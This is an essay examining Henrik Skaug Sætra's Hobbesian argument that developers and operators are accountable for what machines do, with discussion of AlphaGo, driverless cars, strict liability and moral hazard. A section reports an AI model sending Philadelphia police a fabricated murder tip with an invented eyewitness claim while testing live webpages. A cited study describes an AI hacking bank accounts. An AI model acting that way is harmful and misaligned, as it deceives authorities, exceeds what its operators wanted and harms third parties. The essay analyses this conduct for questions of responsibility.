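# Henrik Skaug Sætra's Hobbesian account of machine responsibility

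## The responsibility gap and Hobbes's theory of persons

Henrik Skaug Sætra is a Norwegian political theorist who has written on game theory, environmental ethics and the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). He worked at Østfold University College in 2021 and later at the University of Oslo. In *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, Sætra (2021) addresses the old question of who is responsible when a complicated machine does something nobody planned. He argues that its developers and operators are. His argument draws on Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher best known for defending absolute government, who also had a theory of how one party can act in another's name.

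Sætra thinks the *responsibility gap* is an illusion. The gap is the supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any human responsible, because no human could predict or control what the machine did. He attributes the illusion to a *veil of complexity*, by which he means that modern machines are so intricate that people lose sight of the humans behind them.

### Matthias's argument

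The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do. An operator who runs it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from the specification. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is. The operating manual matters because it gives the operator control by telling her what to expect.

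Machines that learn upset this arrangement, according to Matthias. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in the light of them. She needs knowledge and control.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts by while it is running, so its maker cannot predict or check what it will do in a given situation.
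3. Its operator cannot do so either, and often cannot even supervise it, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and nor does anyone else.
5. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, no one is justly responsible.

Philosophers widely accept that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to act as conditions that most analyses share. Matthias argues mainly for his claims about machines, which he supports with a survey of programming techniques in which the programmer gradually gives up control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every line. An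 expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which people can still read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which nobody can interpret directly, so people can only find out what it has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) also removes the line between training and use, so mistakes become a normal part of the machine's operation. In genetic programming, a simulated evolutionary process writes the program.

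Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift system in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or averted this wait. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible for it. Doing without such machines would avoid the problem, but he does not think that is realistic.

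Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* lifts of this type if it failed to advertise the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and doesn't pursue it. But it is close to Sætra's central claim that whoever chooses to release an unpredictable machine is responsible for what it then does.

### Who believes in the gap

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, and Heather Roff similarly concluded that the weapon is not a moral agent and that its programmers and commanders lack control over it. Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of that harm, and that this is enough control for responsibility. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh also deny that there is a gap, but they base their arguments on how people hold one another responsible,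 a practice Tigard considers flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), review these positions and find little progress in twenty years. They think the parties disagree about something older than AI. Some philosophers hold that capacities such as control determine whether a person *is* responsible, and that blame should depend on those facts. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that the practice of *holding* people responsible comes first and determines what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon found no one who both believes in the gap and agrees with Strawson. Sætra does not fit easily into either group. He gives people's reactions no authority (a man may strike the door he stubbed his toe on, but the door is not to blame), yet he does not base his argument on the agent's capacities alone.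 He asks whom a political community should treat as the owner of an action.

By 2026 the argument had moved on to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to them. Neither the developer nor the user who instructs the agent can predict what it will do, because it may depart from its instructions through its own errors or because a third party has planted other instructions. It could then commit a crime for which no one is responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) does not go that far. It argues that regulators can still hold firms to account, but that a system of accountability that relies on human foresight and control may become "increasingly unworkable". Sætra could accept this, because he does not think responsibility requires foresight.

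*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more awkward case for him, an agent with no human operator and no identifiable owner. Sætra's view is a form of *instrumentalism*, which holds that, for purposes of responsibility, machines are tools of the people who make and use them. That view is hard to apply when nobody is using the tool. One could hold whoever first released the agent responsible, but that person may be impossible to find.

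The dispute therefore remains open. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts its participants into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved; deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty; and those in between, who offer a range of constructive proposals. Sætra is a fairly thorough deflationist.

### Three senses of responsibility

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "responsibility". Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Tigard distinguishes three meanings. *Attributability* concerns whether an action reflects on the agent by expressing her character or commitments. *Answerability* concerns whether others can ask her for her reasons. *Accountability* concerns whether they may blame or penalise her, or make her put things right.

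Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others, as Matthias's lift shows. The engineer who designed it bore the executive no ill will and may have done her work carefully, so we can't judge her character from the half-hour wait. She probably cannot explain why the lift stayed where it did. We can still sensibly ask whether her company should pay. Sætra says that accountability is his main subject, which makes his task easier than it first appears. He has to show only that the makers of a misbehaving machine should be made to bear the consequences, not that they are bad people or could have explained its behaviour.

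### Persons, authors and actors

Sætra turns to chapter 16 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) to say who bears them. For Hobbes, a *person* is anyone whose words or actions count either as his own, which makes him a *natural person*, or as representing those of another, which makes him an *artificial person*. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise or mask, and Hobbes has both the theatre and the law court in mind. An attorney, for example, is an artificial person whenever he speaks for his client.

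Suppose Anna hires Ben to sell her house, and he finds a buyer and signs the contract. Ben is the *actor*, the representative who performs the action, and Anna is the *author*, who owns that action. Ben has *authority*, which for Hobbes is the right to do an action, because Anna gave it to him. The sale binds Anna as if she had signed the contract herself and, in Hobbes's words, "no less subjecteth" her to all its consequences.

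But Ben binds Anna only as far as his commission goes. If he includes her car in the sale without her authority, that part of the bargain does not bind her, because she is not its author. A buyer who doesn't ask what authority Ben has takes that risk himself. If Ben has no authority at all and only pretends to have it, the contract binds him alone, "there being no author but himself".

Hobbes adds that some things cannot be authors. A rector may represent a church and an overseer a bridge, but the church and the bridge own no actions and can give no one authority. This suits Sætra well, since it puts machines on the side of things that own nothing. But Hobbes's overseer is a man who represents a thing, and Sætra also wants to allow for a thing that represents a man. Chapter 16 contains no such case. Sætra describes his account as inspired by Hobbes, and here the inspiration has to stretch.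 (He is not alone in trying it: Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) propose that users lend an autonomous machine their own right to act, which is authorisation in all but name.)

Treating a machine as a representative raises a problem when the machine exceeds its commission. A human representative owns the actions he takes beyond his commission, but a machine cannot if things own no actions. Either the person who deployed the machine gave it unlimited authority, or no one owns the excess and the responsibility gap reappears within Hobbes's own scheme. Sætra's instrumentalism offers a way around this, because a tool has no commission to exceed and whatever it does belongs to its user. Representation then becomes optional, for cases where society finds it useful to treat a machine as an actor.

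It is also unclear how much responsibility authorship carries. Hobbes's remark about consequences concerns covenants, or binding agreements, so it does not directly cover acts such as running someone over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* notes a further puzzle. Hobbes holds that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does, but he says elsewhere that what they do merely out of obedience is the sovereign's action and not theirs. One way to make these passages consistent is to deny that authorising an act makes a person morally responsible for it. This would weaken a Hobbesian theory of moral blame more than a theory of accountability, which needs only the idea that the author bears the consequences.

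### Why people authorise a government

Sætra also takes the social contract from Hobbes. Without a common power to restrain them, people live in fear of violent death. To escape this, each agrees with all the others to authorise a sovereign (one man or an assembly) and to count as the author of what the sovereign does for their peace and safety. They do this for protection, so a government is legitimate as long as it can protect them, and their obligation to obey ends when it no longer can.

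Sætra concludes that a government may not sacrifice some people's safety so that others can grow richer, and he applies this to risky technology. Hobbes gives subjects less protection, because his sovereign makes no covenant with them, judges for itself what their safety requires, and cannot do them an injustice. Both writers give government the same purpose, but the idea that individuals are protected against their government's economic policy comes more from Sætra than from Hobbes.

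### Sætra's argument in outline

With these pieces in place the argument of the 2021 paper goes like this:

1. Only a natural person can own actions. An artificial person acts for an author, who owns what it does.
2. Present machines are not natural persons. They have no will or intentions of their own, and their movements come from the design that people gave them. They are tools, or at most representatives.
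3. Unpredictability does not alter this. Machines are unpredictable in practice, because human minds are limited, but not in principle. Even if they were, it would not matter, because someone still chose to deploy them.
4. So humans are accountable for what machines do, and the appearance of a gap comes from the veil of complexity.
5. To excuse people on grounds of unpredictability would create a *moral hazard*, an incentive to take more risk when others bear the cost. Developers would gain by building opaque machines, or by saying that their machines were opaque when they were not.
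6. How much risk to accept for the sake of innovation, and whether to give some machines a restricted legal personhood, are political questions. A society may answer them as it judges best, within the limits that its members' safety sets.

Sætra calls responsibility a political question, meaning that philosophical views about moral agency may inform the answer but do not determine it. A legislature that assigns responsibility for machines does not first need to find out whether they have minds. This is a sensible way to make law, but it does not quite answer Matthias, who objected that it is *unjust* to hold people responsible for what they could not control, because a legislature can pass an unjust law. Sætra therefore has to show that the decision to deploy an unpredictable machine is enough control to make accountability fair. He relies on examples to do this, chiefly a program that beat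 a champion at the board game Go and a gun that fires at random.

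## AlphaGo and the random gun: who owns what a machine does

### Who beat Lee Sedol?

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost a five-game match in Seoul to AlphaGo, a program written by Google's AI company DeepMind. Sætra argues that the people at DeepMind beat Lee, because they had the computer run AlphaGo. People write code, a compiler turns it into files that a computer can execute, and an operating system runs those files on a physical machine. Sætra thinks that seeing these parts makes it less appealing to ask whether the compiler is a co-author of the moves.

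This sounds wrong, because nobody on the team could have beaten Lee unaided. They couldn't foresee AlphaGo's moves, which went beyond what the top human players understood. Sætra grants that it feels wrong but gives the feeling no weight. In his view, the programmers deserve praise for their programming, not for their skill at Go. Machines let people use one skill to excel at another, and he thinks programming now makes this possible in most areas of life.

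Sætra compares AlphaGo to an exoskeleton. A physically weak person builds a powered suit and beats the world's strongest man in a contest of strength. Sætra says the builder has really won, "without question", unless the rules prohibit exoskeletons, in which case he has cheated. The comparison answers the complaint about skill well, but it doesn't help much with control, because the wearer of an exoskeleton decides what to lift and when, whereas nobody at DeepMind decided where AlphaGo would put its next stone.

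Because the builder also wears the suit himself, the example doesn't show whether he owns the win as its builder or as its user. If he lends the suit to a friend, the friend wins the contest and the builder can claim at most an engineering prize. Sætra similarly says that a player can win at Go with AlphaGo's help where the rules allow assistance. So the win sometimes belongs to the user and sometimes to the programmer. Sætra writes of "developers and/or operators" and largely leaves the choice between them to others. The choice made no difference in Seoul because DeepMind was both AlphaGo's developer and its operator.

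The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 that humans and automated systems act together in a kind of *collaborative agency*. Sætra accepts Nyholm's procedure for finding the responsible human but sees no need for the collaboration, because there is "no one with whom to share the glory". Sætra seems right about accountability, since a partner that can't pay, apologise or suffer a penalty doesn't reduce anyone else's share of it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, add the practical worry that if everybody in a group is responsible, nobody may end up accountable.

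Sætra deals with machine-written code in an endnote. He says that even if a machine writes the code, human effort created that machine, so the code is "ultimately attributable to human beings". This argument is too quick, because the same reasoning would trace the code past the programmers to their teachers and employers. Sætra himself objects to purely causal accounts of responsibility because they give no place to stop. If the tracing stops at DeepMind, it must be because people there chose to build AlphaGo and run it.

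### Two replies to unpredictability

Sætra replies to Matthias that machines are unpredictable only in practice, and that it wouldn't matter if they were unpredictable in principle.

Sætra supports the first by saying that a being with much greater cognitive powers than a human could follow AlphaGo's learning process and work out the result. He also quotes the philosopher Michael Robillard's claim that robot actions are "fully constitutive of the programmer's decisions and intentions". This claim is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo, whose programmers intended it to win but could not have intended moves they didn't understand.

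The first reply makes the machine less mysterious and supports Sætra's view that AlphaGo has no will of its own. But it doesn't answer Matthias's argument, which depends on what the maker could know. It doesn't help an engineer who can't predict the machine that a superior being could. Such a being could perhaps predict people too, and nobody would conclude that parents own what their grown-up children do. A machine that keeps learning while in use is even harder to predict, because one would also have to predict everyone and everything it encounters.

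The argument therefore depends on the second reply, which Sætra supports with an example. X writes a program that outputs 0 or 1 at random every minute. X connects it to a real gun, aims the gun at the street outside the house and switches the program on. The gun fires whenever the output is 1. Few people walk past, but one day a police officer comes to the door about a body on the pavement. X explains that the machine must have done it, and that X had no idea when it would shoot.

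Nobody would accept this as an excuse, because X can be practically certain that the gun will fire within an hour, even without knowing whether it will fire in the next minute. The chance that it doesn't fire for *n* minutes is (1/2)ⁿ. For ten minutes that is 1/1024, or about 0.1%. Over an hour X should expect thirty shots, and the chance of none is less than one in a billion billion.

The quiet street doesn't do much to reduce X's responsibility either. Suppose twenty people walk past each day and each spends three seconds in the line of fire. The program makes its choice once a minute, so each walker has a 1/20 chance of being there when it does. Half the choices fire the gun, so each has a 1/40 chance of being shot. The probability that all twenty get past safely is (39/40)²⁰, or about 60%. Over a week it falls to about 3%. X therefore knows that the gun is very likely to shoot someone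 within a week, though not who or when.

The example also shows that the first reply adds little. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, so someone who knew the program's starting state could predict every shot. If X replaced the calculation with a detector that responds to radioactive decay, X would be exactly as responsible as before, even though, on the usual understanding of physics, no being, however intelligent, could then predict the shots.

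Sætra says that the principles involved in AI are "exactly the same" as in the gun, only with more complexity. But the gun has only two possible outcomes, a shot and no shot, and X knows the odds of each and what a shot would do. Matthias's argument is strongest where a learning machine does a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. AlphaGo doesn't help Sætra here, because its moves astonished people but were all legal moves in Go. Neither of his two main examples involves a machine that could do something outside a known range.

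A closer model of the hard case would be a box that performs one of a million actions each minute. X has inspected a thousand of them and found them harmless. One of the others opens the valve on a neighbour's gas supply. X knows less here than with the gun and could not have guarded against a gas leak in particular, but X switched the box on knowing that most of its actions were uninspected. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler makes this point about AI. Designers and users choose it knowing that they can't predict how it will do the job, and he thinks they remain responsible.

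Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke answer that knowing something may go wrong doesn't make a person responsible when it does. Someone who goes on holiday knows that a mugger might attack him or that the plane might crash, and if either happens it isn't his fault. These are odd examples, because the traveller is the victim and a mugger is himself a responsible agent. A better example would be a careful driver who hits a child running out between parked cars. She knew the risk and chose to drive, but most people would still not blame her.

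The driver differs from X because she had a good reason to take the risk and took reasonable care over it, while X had no reason to aim a gun at the street. The gun example therefore shows that not knowing when or whom a machine will hurt is no excuse for recklessness. But it doesn't show that the developer Matthias had in mind, who has carefully tested a useful machine, is in X's position.

### Acts beyond the commission

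Sætra could try to fill this gap with Hobbes's view that authors own what they have authorised, whether or not they foresaw it. But Sætra needs an account of things that represent people, and Hobbes, as noted earlier, describes the reverse.

The match in Seoul included an example of the kind of representation Hobbes describes, in which a person acts for a thing. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Like the overseer who acts for a bridge, he had his authority from the thing's owners, as Hobbes requires. Even children and madmen, who can own no actions while they lack reason, appear in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* ("Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated," Standard Ebooks edition) only as people whom a guardian represents, never as representatives of someone else.

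A recent case shows why this matters, though Sætra wrote five years before it happened and the application of Hobbes to it is not his. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the model's task, in Anthropic's words, as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote, among other things, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the site contained no description of the killer. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October and found it in the site's records, labelled as spam. No investigator had received it.

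According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms.

The tip was arguably within the model's commission, since the task was open-ended and the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. But nobody had asked for false evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists, as one category of misbehaviour, a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", which suggests that the company regards such acts as outside what it wanted.

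If the tip was outside the commission, nobody owns it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 can't own what it does outside its commission the way a human representative would. Under Hobbes's limit on what authors own, a company would also benefit from adding prohibitions, because it would not own the kinds of harm it had forbidden and could disown nearly everything with a long enough list.

Perhaps Anthropic gave the model authority "without stint", as Hobbes's subjects give their sovereign. Anthropic would then own everything the model does, including its words. But *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model produced an eyewitness account. If those words are Anthropic's, a company has told the police that it remembers seeing someone in the street, and a representative can't remember things for someone else the way he can sign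 a contract for her.

Besides the ordinary author, Hobbes recognises a conditional one, the *surety*, who undertakes to do something if another person fails to do it. A company could stand surety for its machines and make good whatever they got wrong. This arrangement is attractive, but a surety stands behind someone who has an obligation, and a machine has none, so we would have to pretend that it had one.

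### The decision to deploy

Sætra has a better reply, which doesn't depend on what the machine was authorised to do. He says that building a random killing machine isn't a crime but deploying it is, and that people keep control of a machine "in terms of development and deployment" even when they can't control everything it does. On this view, X owns aiming the gun at the street and turning it on. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic owns the decision to run a model on randomly chosen live webpages with nothing to stop it from submitting forms, whether or not the tip fell inside the commission.

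The police and Anthropic seem to have looked at it this way. In the statement Fortune quotes, the police said that technology companies must take the steps needed to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Neither discussed what the model had authority to do.

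It is hard to see what Hobbes adds to this argument. If a person does something herself, it is her act on any theory, and Hobbes's distinction between authors and actors matters only when someone else acts for her. His chapter is more useful for machines that make bargains. If a program orders groceries or books a flight for someone, the shop and the airline need to know whether the order binds her, and Hobbes wrote his rules about covenants for questions like that. Sætra can also take from Hobbes the idea that a natural person is one whose actions others *consider* his own, which makes ownership partly a matter of convention. This idea fits Sætra's claim that responsibility is a political question, but the argument from deployment does not depend on it.

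That argument also proves less than Sætra wants. Suppose two companies run the same test with the same care, but only one company's model sends a false tip. If that company must answer for the tip as well as for the risk it took, Sætra needs a principle that links the decision to test with the particular result, including results of a kind no one foresaw.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's account starts from the freedom to act without interference. Society grants people this freedom on the condition that they respect it in others and accept blame or punishment when they don't. A machine can't meet that condition, so it has no such freedom. Its user lends it her own freedom and keeps the duties that came with it. This account deals better than Hobbes's with a machine that does something its user never asked for, because she is still bound to respect other people's rights. Her responsibility doesn't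 depend on foresight either, since they say that a person who uses a machine for her own ends is responsible "regardless of the odds".

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke then soften this considerably. The user is responsible for using a machine that might cause harm, not for everything it does, and only in the limited way appropriate to someone who meant no harm. They compare her to a man who helps a stranger load furniture into a car and later learns it was being stolen. They say he has to answer for having helped. Perhaps he does, but most people would let the matter drop once he explained, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke set out to find someone to blame. They also hold the user alone responsible unless the manufacturer was negligent, whereas Sætra allows that both may be responsible. The Philadelphia case doesn't show which view is right, because Anthropic both made the model and was using it.

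In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses agency law, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others, to analyse AI agents, without claiming that it legally applies to them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary from 2006, excludes computer programs, calling them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a view close to Sætra's. Kolt thinks the technology has advanced since then, and that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors".

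Agency law defines what a commission includes more fully than Hobbes does. An agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, even where the instructions don't cover the case. If Anthropic had asked a temporary worker to try things out on random webpages, she would not need to be told not to send the police false evidence. By that standard, the tip went beyond the commission. But a principal may also be liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Such liability covers harm outside the agent's authority and doesn't require the agent to own anything. It is close to Sætra's argument from deployment, with negligence as the link between the decision and the harm.

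Kolt sees two problems with carrying this over to AI. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control she has, so if the rule were applied naively, operators could escape liability by controlling their machines less. Kolt quotes another legal scholar, Matthew Oliver, on this danger. In Hobbes the danger is the reverse, since an author escapes by forbidding more. The other problem is that liability for negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so unpredictable. Keeping the limit may let a company escape liability when its machine does something wholly new, which would bring back Matthias's responsibility gap, but dropping it would make companies pay for harms that no amount of care would have prevented. The limit would not have helped Anthropic much in Philadelphia, because it had told the model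 not to submit anything destructive and so had evidently considered that a model on live websites might submit something harmful.

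## A driverless car that kills: liability, punishment and legal personhood

People have good reasons to use a driverless car, unlike a gun that fires at random. Sætra imagines two commuters, A and B, in a place where driverless cars are legal and lightly regulated, so ordinary traffic law decides who is responsible for an accident. A's car has only basic assistance and safety features, and A causes no accidents. B switches on every automatic feature in his car, leans back and reads. His car runs over a group of pedestrians in a confusing situation it hasn't encountered before. B tells the police that he had no idea what such an advanced car would do and that he only wanted to get to work.

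Sætra compares B to an archer who shoots at a target in a crowded square, misses and kills a bystander. Nobody would think the archer less responsible than a marksman who missed with a sniper rifle, just because a bow is harder to control. The archer chose to use a bow there, just as B chose to let the car drive.

The comparison assumes that the driverless car is the less accurate weapon, but it may not be. Nobody can predict which situation the car will mishandle, but people can still count how often it hits someone. Suppose it hits one pedestrian in every 100 million kilometres and human drivers hit two (both figures are invented). Then A's driving corresponds to the bow, the less accurate weapon. B might still be at fault for something other than relying on a machine he couldn't predict, such as ignoring the manufacturer's instruction to watch the road.

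Another example supports Sætra's argument better. Someone sends a car out onto the streets to learn to drive by trial and error. Matthias thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the unforeseen errors of a machine that learns by making them. Sætra replies that a person who chooses trial and error as a method is responsible for the errors. This is surely right about what he calls an "infant vehicle" in traffic, because the danger is obvious and there are safer ways for it to learn. He notes that Norway lets companies test autonomous vehicles in limited deployments known as regulatory sandboxes.

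### Strict liability or a duty of care

For Sætra, responsibility for an accident depends on whether the developers followed due process and on how, when and where someone deployed the machine. He also puts the burden of proof on designers of opaque systems, who should answer for "any actions they cannot demonstrate not to result from their designs". If B's car swerves onto the pavement, its maker is accountable unless it can show that something else was the cause, such as a hacker or an owner who had altered the software. This gives makers a reason to keep good records, because they would need to reconstruct an accident to clear themselves.

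It is hard to tell whether this is *strict liability*, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault, or a duty of care, under which a company pays only if it was careless. Sætra calls for "general, strict laws of liability", but he also wants the law to describe the diligence it expects of anyone who deploys a machine. And he objects to ignoring people's intentions because we could then attribute every accident to somebody, an outcome he thinks undesirable and one that strict liability comes close to producing.

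The choice matters when a company has tested its car thoroughly, restricted it to suitable roads and warned its customers, and the car still kills someone. The company pays under strict liability but not under a duty of care. Perhaps the best way to make the paper consistent is to apply a duty of care to machines that people can inspect and strict liability to opaque ones, because a court will struggle to judge how carefully someone designed a machine that nobody understands. Sætra's rule about proof suggests this distinction, though he doesn't make it himself.

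Hobbes gives strict liability less support than one might expect. Chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, lists what excuses a crime completely, such as having no means of knowing the law, acting under threat of immediate death, or stealing food in a famine. Accident isn't on the list, but the omission proves little because Hobbes doesn't discuss accidental killing in the chapter. He does say that whoever acts voluntarily "accepteth all the known consequences" of the action. He is writing about criminals who didn't know the penalty, but the limit to "known" consequences fits Matthias's position better than Sætra's.

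Hobbes discussed accidents directly in a dialogue between a philosopher and a student on the common laws of England (Hobbes, 2007). In one example, a carman drives his cart through a crowd in Cheapside, London, and kills a man without malice. The philosopher says that this may be a felony even though the carman's business was lawful. The carman "saw there was very great danger", so a court may infer that he was willing to risk killing somebody, and by the same reasoning Sætra's archer is plainly guilty.

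The philosopher is much more lenient about harm that nobody could see coming. The jurist Sir Edward Coke held that a person who kills by accident while doing something unlawful commits murder. The philosopher answers with the example of a boy who, while stealing apples, falls from the tree onto a man and breaks his neck. The boy must make restitution for the trespass, but he "ought to be quit of the killing". This point is about crime and doesn't settle whether the dead man's family could claim compensation. But it makes guilt depend on the danger a person could see, while Sætra holds that foresight doesn't matter. B resembles the carman if he knew that his car coped badly with crowds. If he had every reason to think it safe, he is closer to the boy, and unlike the boy he was doing nothing unlawful.

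### Moral hazard

Sætra can do without guilt if he relies on incentives instead. Some invented figures show how the moral hazard he warns of would work for the maker of a driverless car. Suppose that without further testing the car has a 6% chance of causing an accident that costs 100 million. Testing costs 2 million and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected loss is then 6 million without testing and 1 million with it, so testing saves 5 million for an outlay of 2 million. Whether the firm tests depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay:

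| The firm's liability | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 million | 3 million | Test |
| None | 0 | 2 million | Don't test |
| Capped at 10 million | 0.6 million | 2.1 million | Don't test |

The firm absolved by law skips the test because other people would bear the loss. The firm with capped liability also skips it, although it would have to pay something. With these numbers, testing would save the second firm money only if the cap exceeded 40 million.

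The figures also support Sætra's worry about deliberately opaque machines. If the law excused makers of unpredictable machines, a firm would face expected costs of 3 million for a car that engineers could explain and none for an inscrutable one. It would then be worth the firm's while to spend up to 3 million making its car inscrutable, though it would be cheaper just to claim that the car was.

This is a good argument against absolving firms, but it doesn't show that strict liability is better than a duty of care. Suppose that, under a duty of care, courts can find out that a firm skipped the test and treat that as carelessness. A firm that tests then spends 2 million and owes nothing further, while one that doesn't test faces an expected bill of 6 million, so firms will test under either rule. The difference is that the firm bears the 1% risk that remains after testing under strict liability,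 while victims bear it under a duty of care.

That difference affects whether the firm sells the car at all. Suppose the firm would earn 2.5 million before paying for tests and accidents. Under a duty of care, it spends 2 million on testing and sells the car at a profit of half a million, even though testing and accidents together cost 3 million. Under strict liability, the firm would pay the full 3 million and lose half a million, so it doesn't sell the car. Strict liability therefore has an advantage when a machine isn't worth its risks even after careful testing.

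### The innovation objection

Matthias and the philosopher David Gunkel both worry that holding makers responsible will stifle innovation. Sætra agrees that it will make developers cautious, but thinks this is good. He relies on his principle that a government may not trade some people's safety for other people's wealth, and he calls stifling innovation "at times both necessary and legitimate". He would let firms deploy what they like within general rules of liability, provided they answer for it afterwards. He doesn't propose that officials approve each machine in advance, because he thinks that would change innovation too drastically.

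This reply works well against someone who wants faster growth at the pedestrians' expense, but less well if the new machine would itself make people safer. Suppose the car in the example would spare other road users 1 million in accidents that human drivers would have caused. It now brings 3.5 million in benefits for 3 million in costs, so it is worth having, but under strict liability the firm still loses half a million and won't sell it. The rule then protects people from the driverless car but leaves them in more danger from human drivers. Sætra's contrast between safety and wealth doesn't tell a government what to do here, because either choice prevents some accidents. He allows innovation whose benefits outweigh the added risk, so he could accept some help for this firm.

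### Limited liability machines

One kind of help Sætra considers is a *limited liability machine*, a machine with restricted legal personhood modeled on a limited company. A company's shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. The law might likewise make the car itself liable, up to the value of a fund or insurance policy held in its name, and free its makers and owners from liability for the rest. Its personhood would be a legal fiction that society adopted because it was useful.

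Sætra admits that this would create "clear moral hazards", and the example shows how serious they could be. With liability capped at 10 million, the firm sells the car untested because it earns 2.5 million and expects to pay only 0.6 million. But the untested car costs society 6 million and brings benefits of only 3.5 million, so it does more harm than good. A grant of 0.6 million to the firm, with full liability kept in place, would have put the tested car on the road instead. The government could also offer the cap only to firms that had tested their cars, which fits Sætra's demand for diligence, but accident victims would still be left without 90 million of the 100 million they had lost unless somebody else paid.

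Sætra writes that human responsibility would remain intact and that society "would merely have decided to share it". Hobbes makes a similar point about crime in *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*. He says that a known punishment too small to deter people is "an invitement" to the act, and that a ruler who gives people hope of impunity has a part in the offence. By analogy, a government that caps liability for driverless cars would have a part in the accidents. But unless the government also pays compensation, the pedestrians who are hit bear the loss, which is hard to reconcile with Sætra's own principle about safety and wealth.

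### The retribution gap

Money may not satisfy the pedestrians' families. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer a wrong want to see someone punished for it, and that robots will increasingly cause harms for which nobody deserves punishment. A robot is not an appropriate target for punishment, and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*. Tigard discusses two lorries that each run over a child, one driverless and one with a human driver. People know whom to be angry with only when there is a driver.

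Sætra answers that the purpose of punishment in Hobbes is to correct behaviour, not to satisfy anger, and that much political philosophy is about escaping the effects of people's desire for revenge. *Leviathan* supports his reading of Hobbes. In chapter 15, Hobbes makes it a law of nature that people who return evil for evil should look to the good that will follow, not the greatness of the evil past. In chapter 28, he defines punishment as an evil that public authority inflicts for breaking the law, so that people's wills may "the better be disposed to obedience". Punishing a car would be pointless by this standard, but fining its maker might not be.

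Sætra also says that the humans responsible for the machine are suitable people to blame. This is less convincing, because Hobbes's definition of punishment requires that the person punished has broken a law. A company that meets every legal requirement and then pays damages under strict liability has broken no law. The families can be compensated, but they have no one to punish, which is the situation Danaher described. Sætra can still use his first answer to dismiss their wish for punishment, but his second answer doesn't satisfy that wish.

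He makes one concession to that wish. If people's sense of injustice becomes strong enough, they may reject the legal system and take matters into their own hands, so a government must treat their anger as a danger even if the anger has no value in itself. This is a large concession for a follower of Hobbes, since government exists to prevent disorder. Its size depends on whether people actually blame machines and whether blaming a human instead would satisfy them.

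Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, provide some evidence that people blame a machine that chooses harmful means, though less than they blame a human who makes the same choice. They told 50 people in Britain and the United States about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and participants blamed the user (87) more than the AI (47). The researchers also reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human got 94 and the AI about 25.

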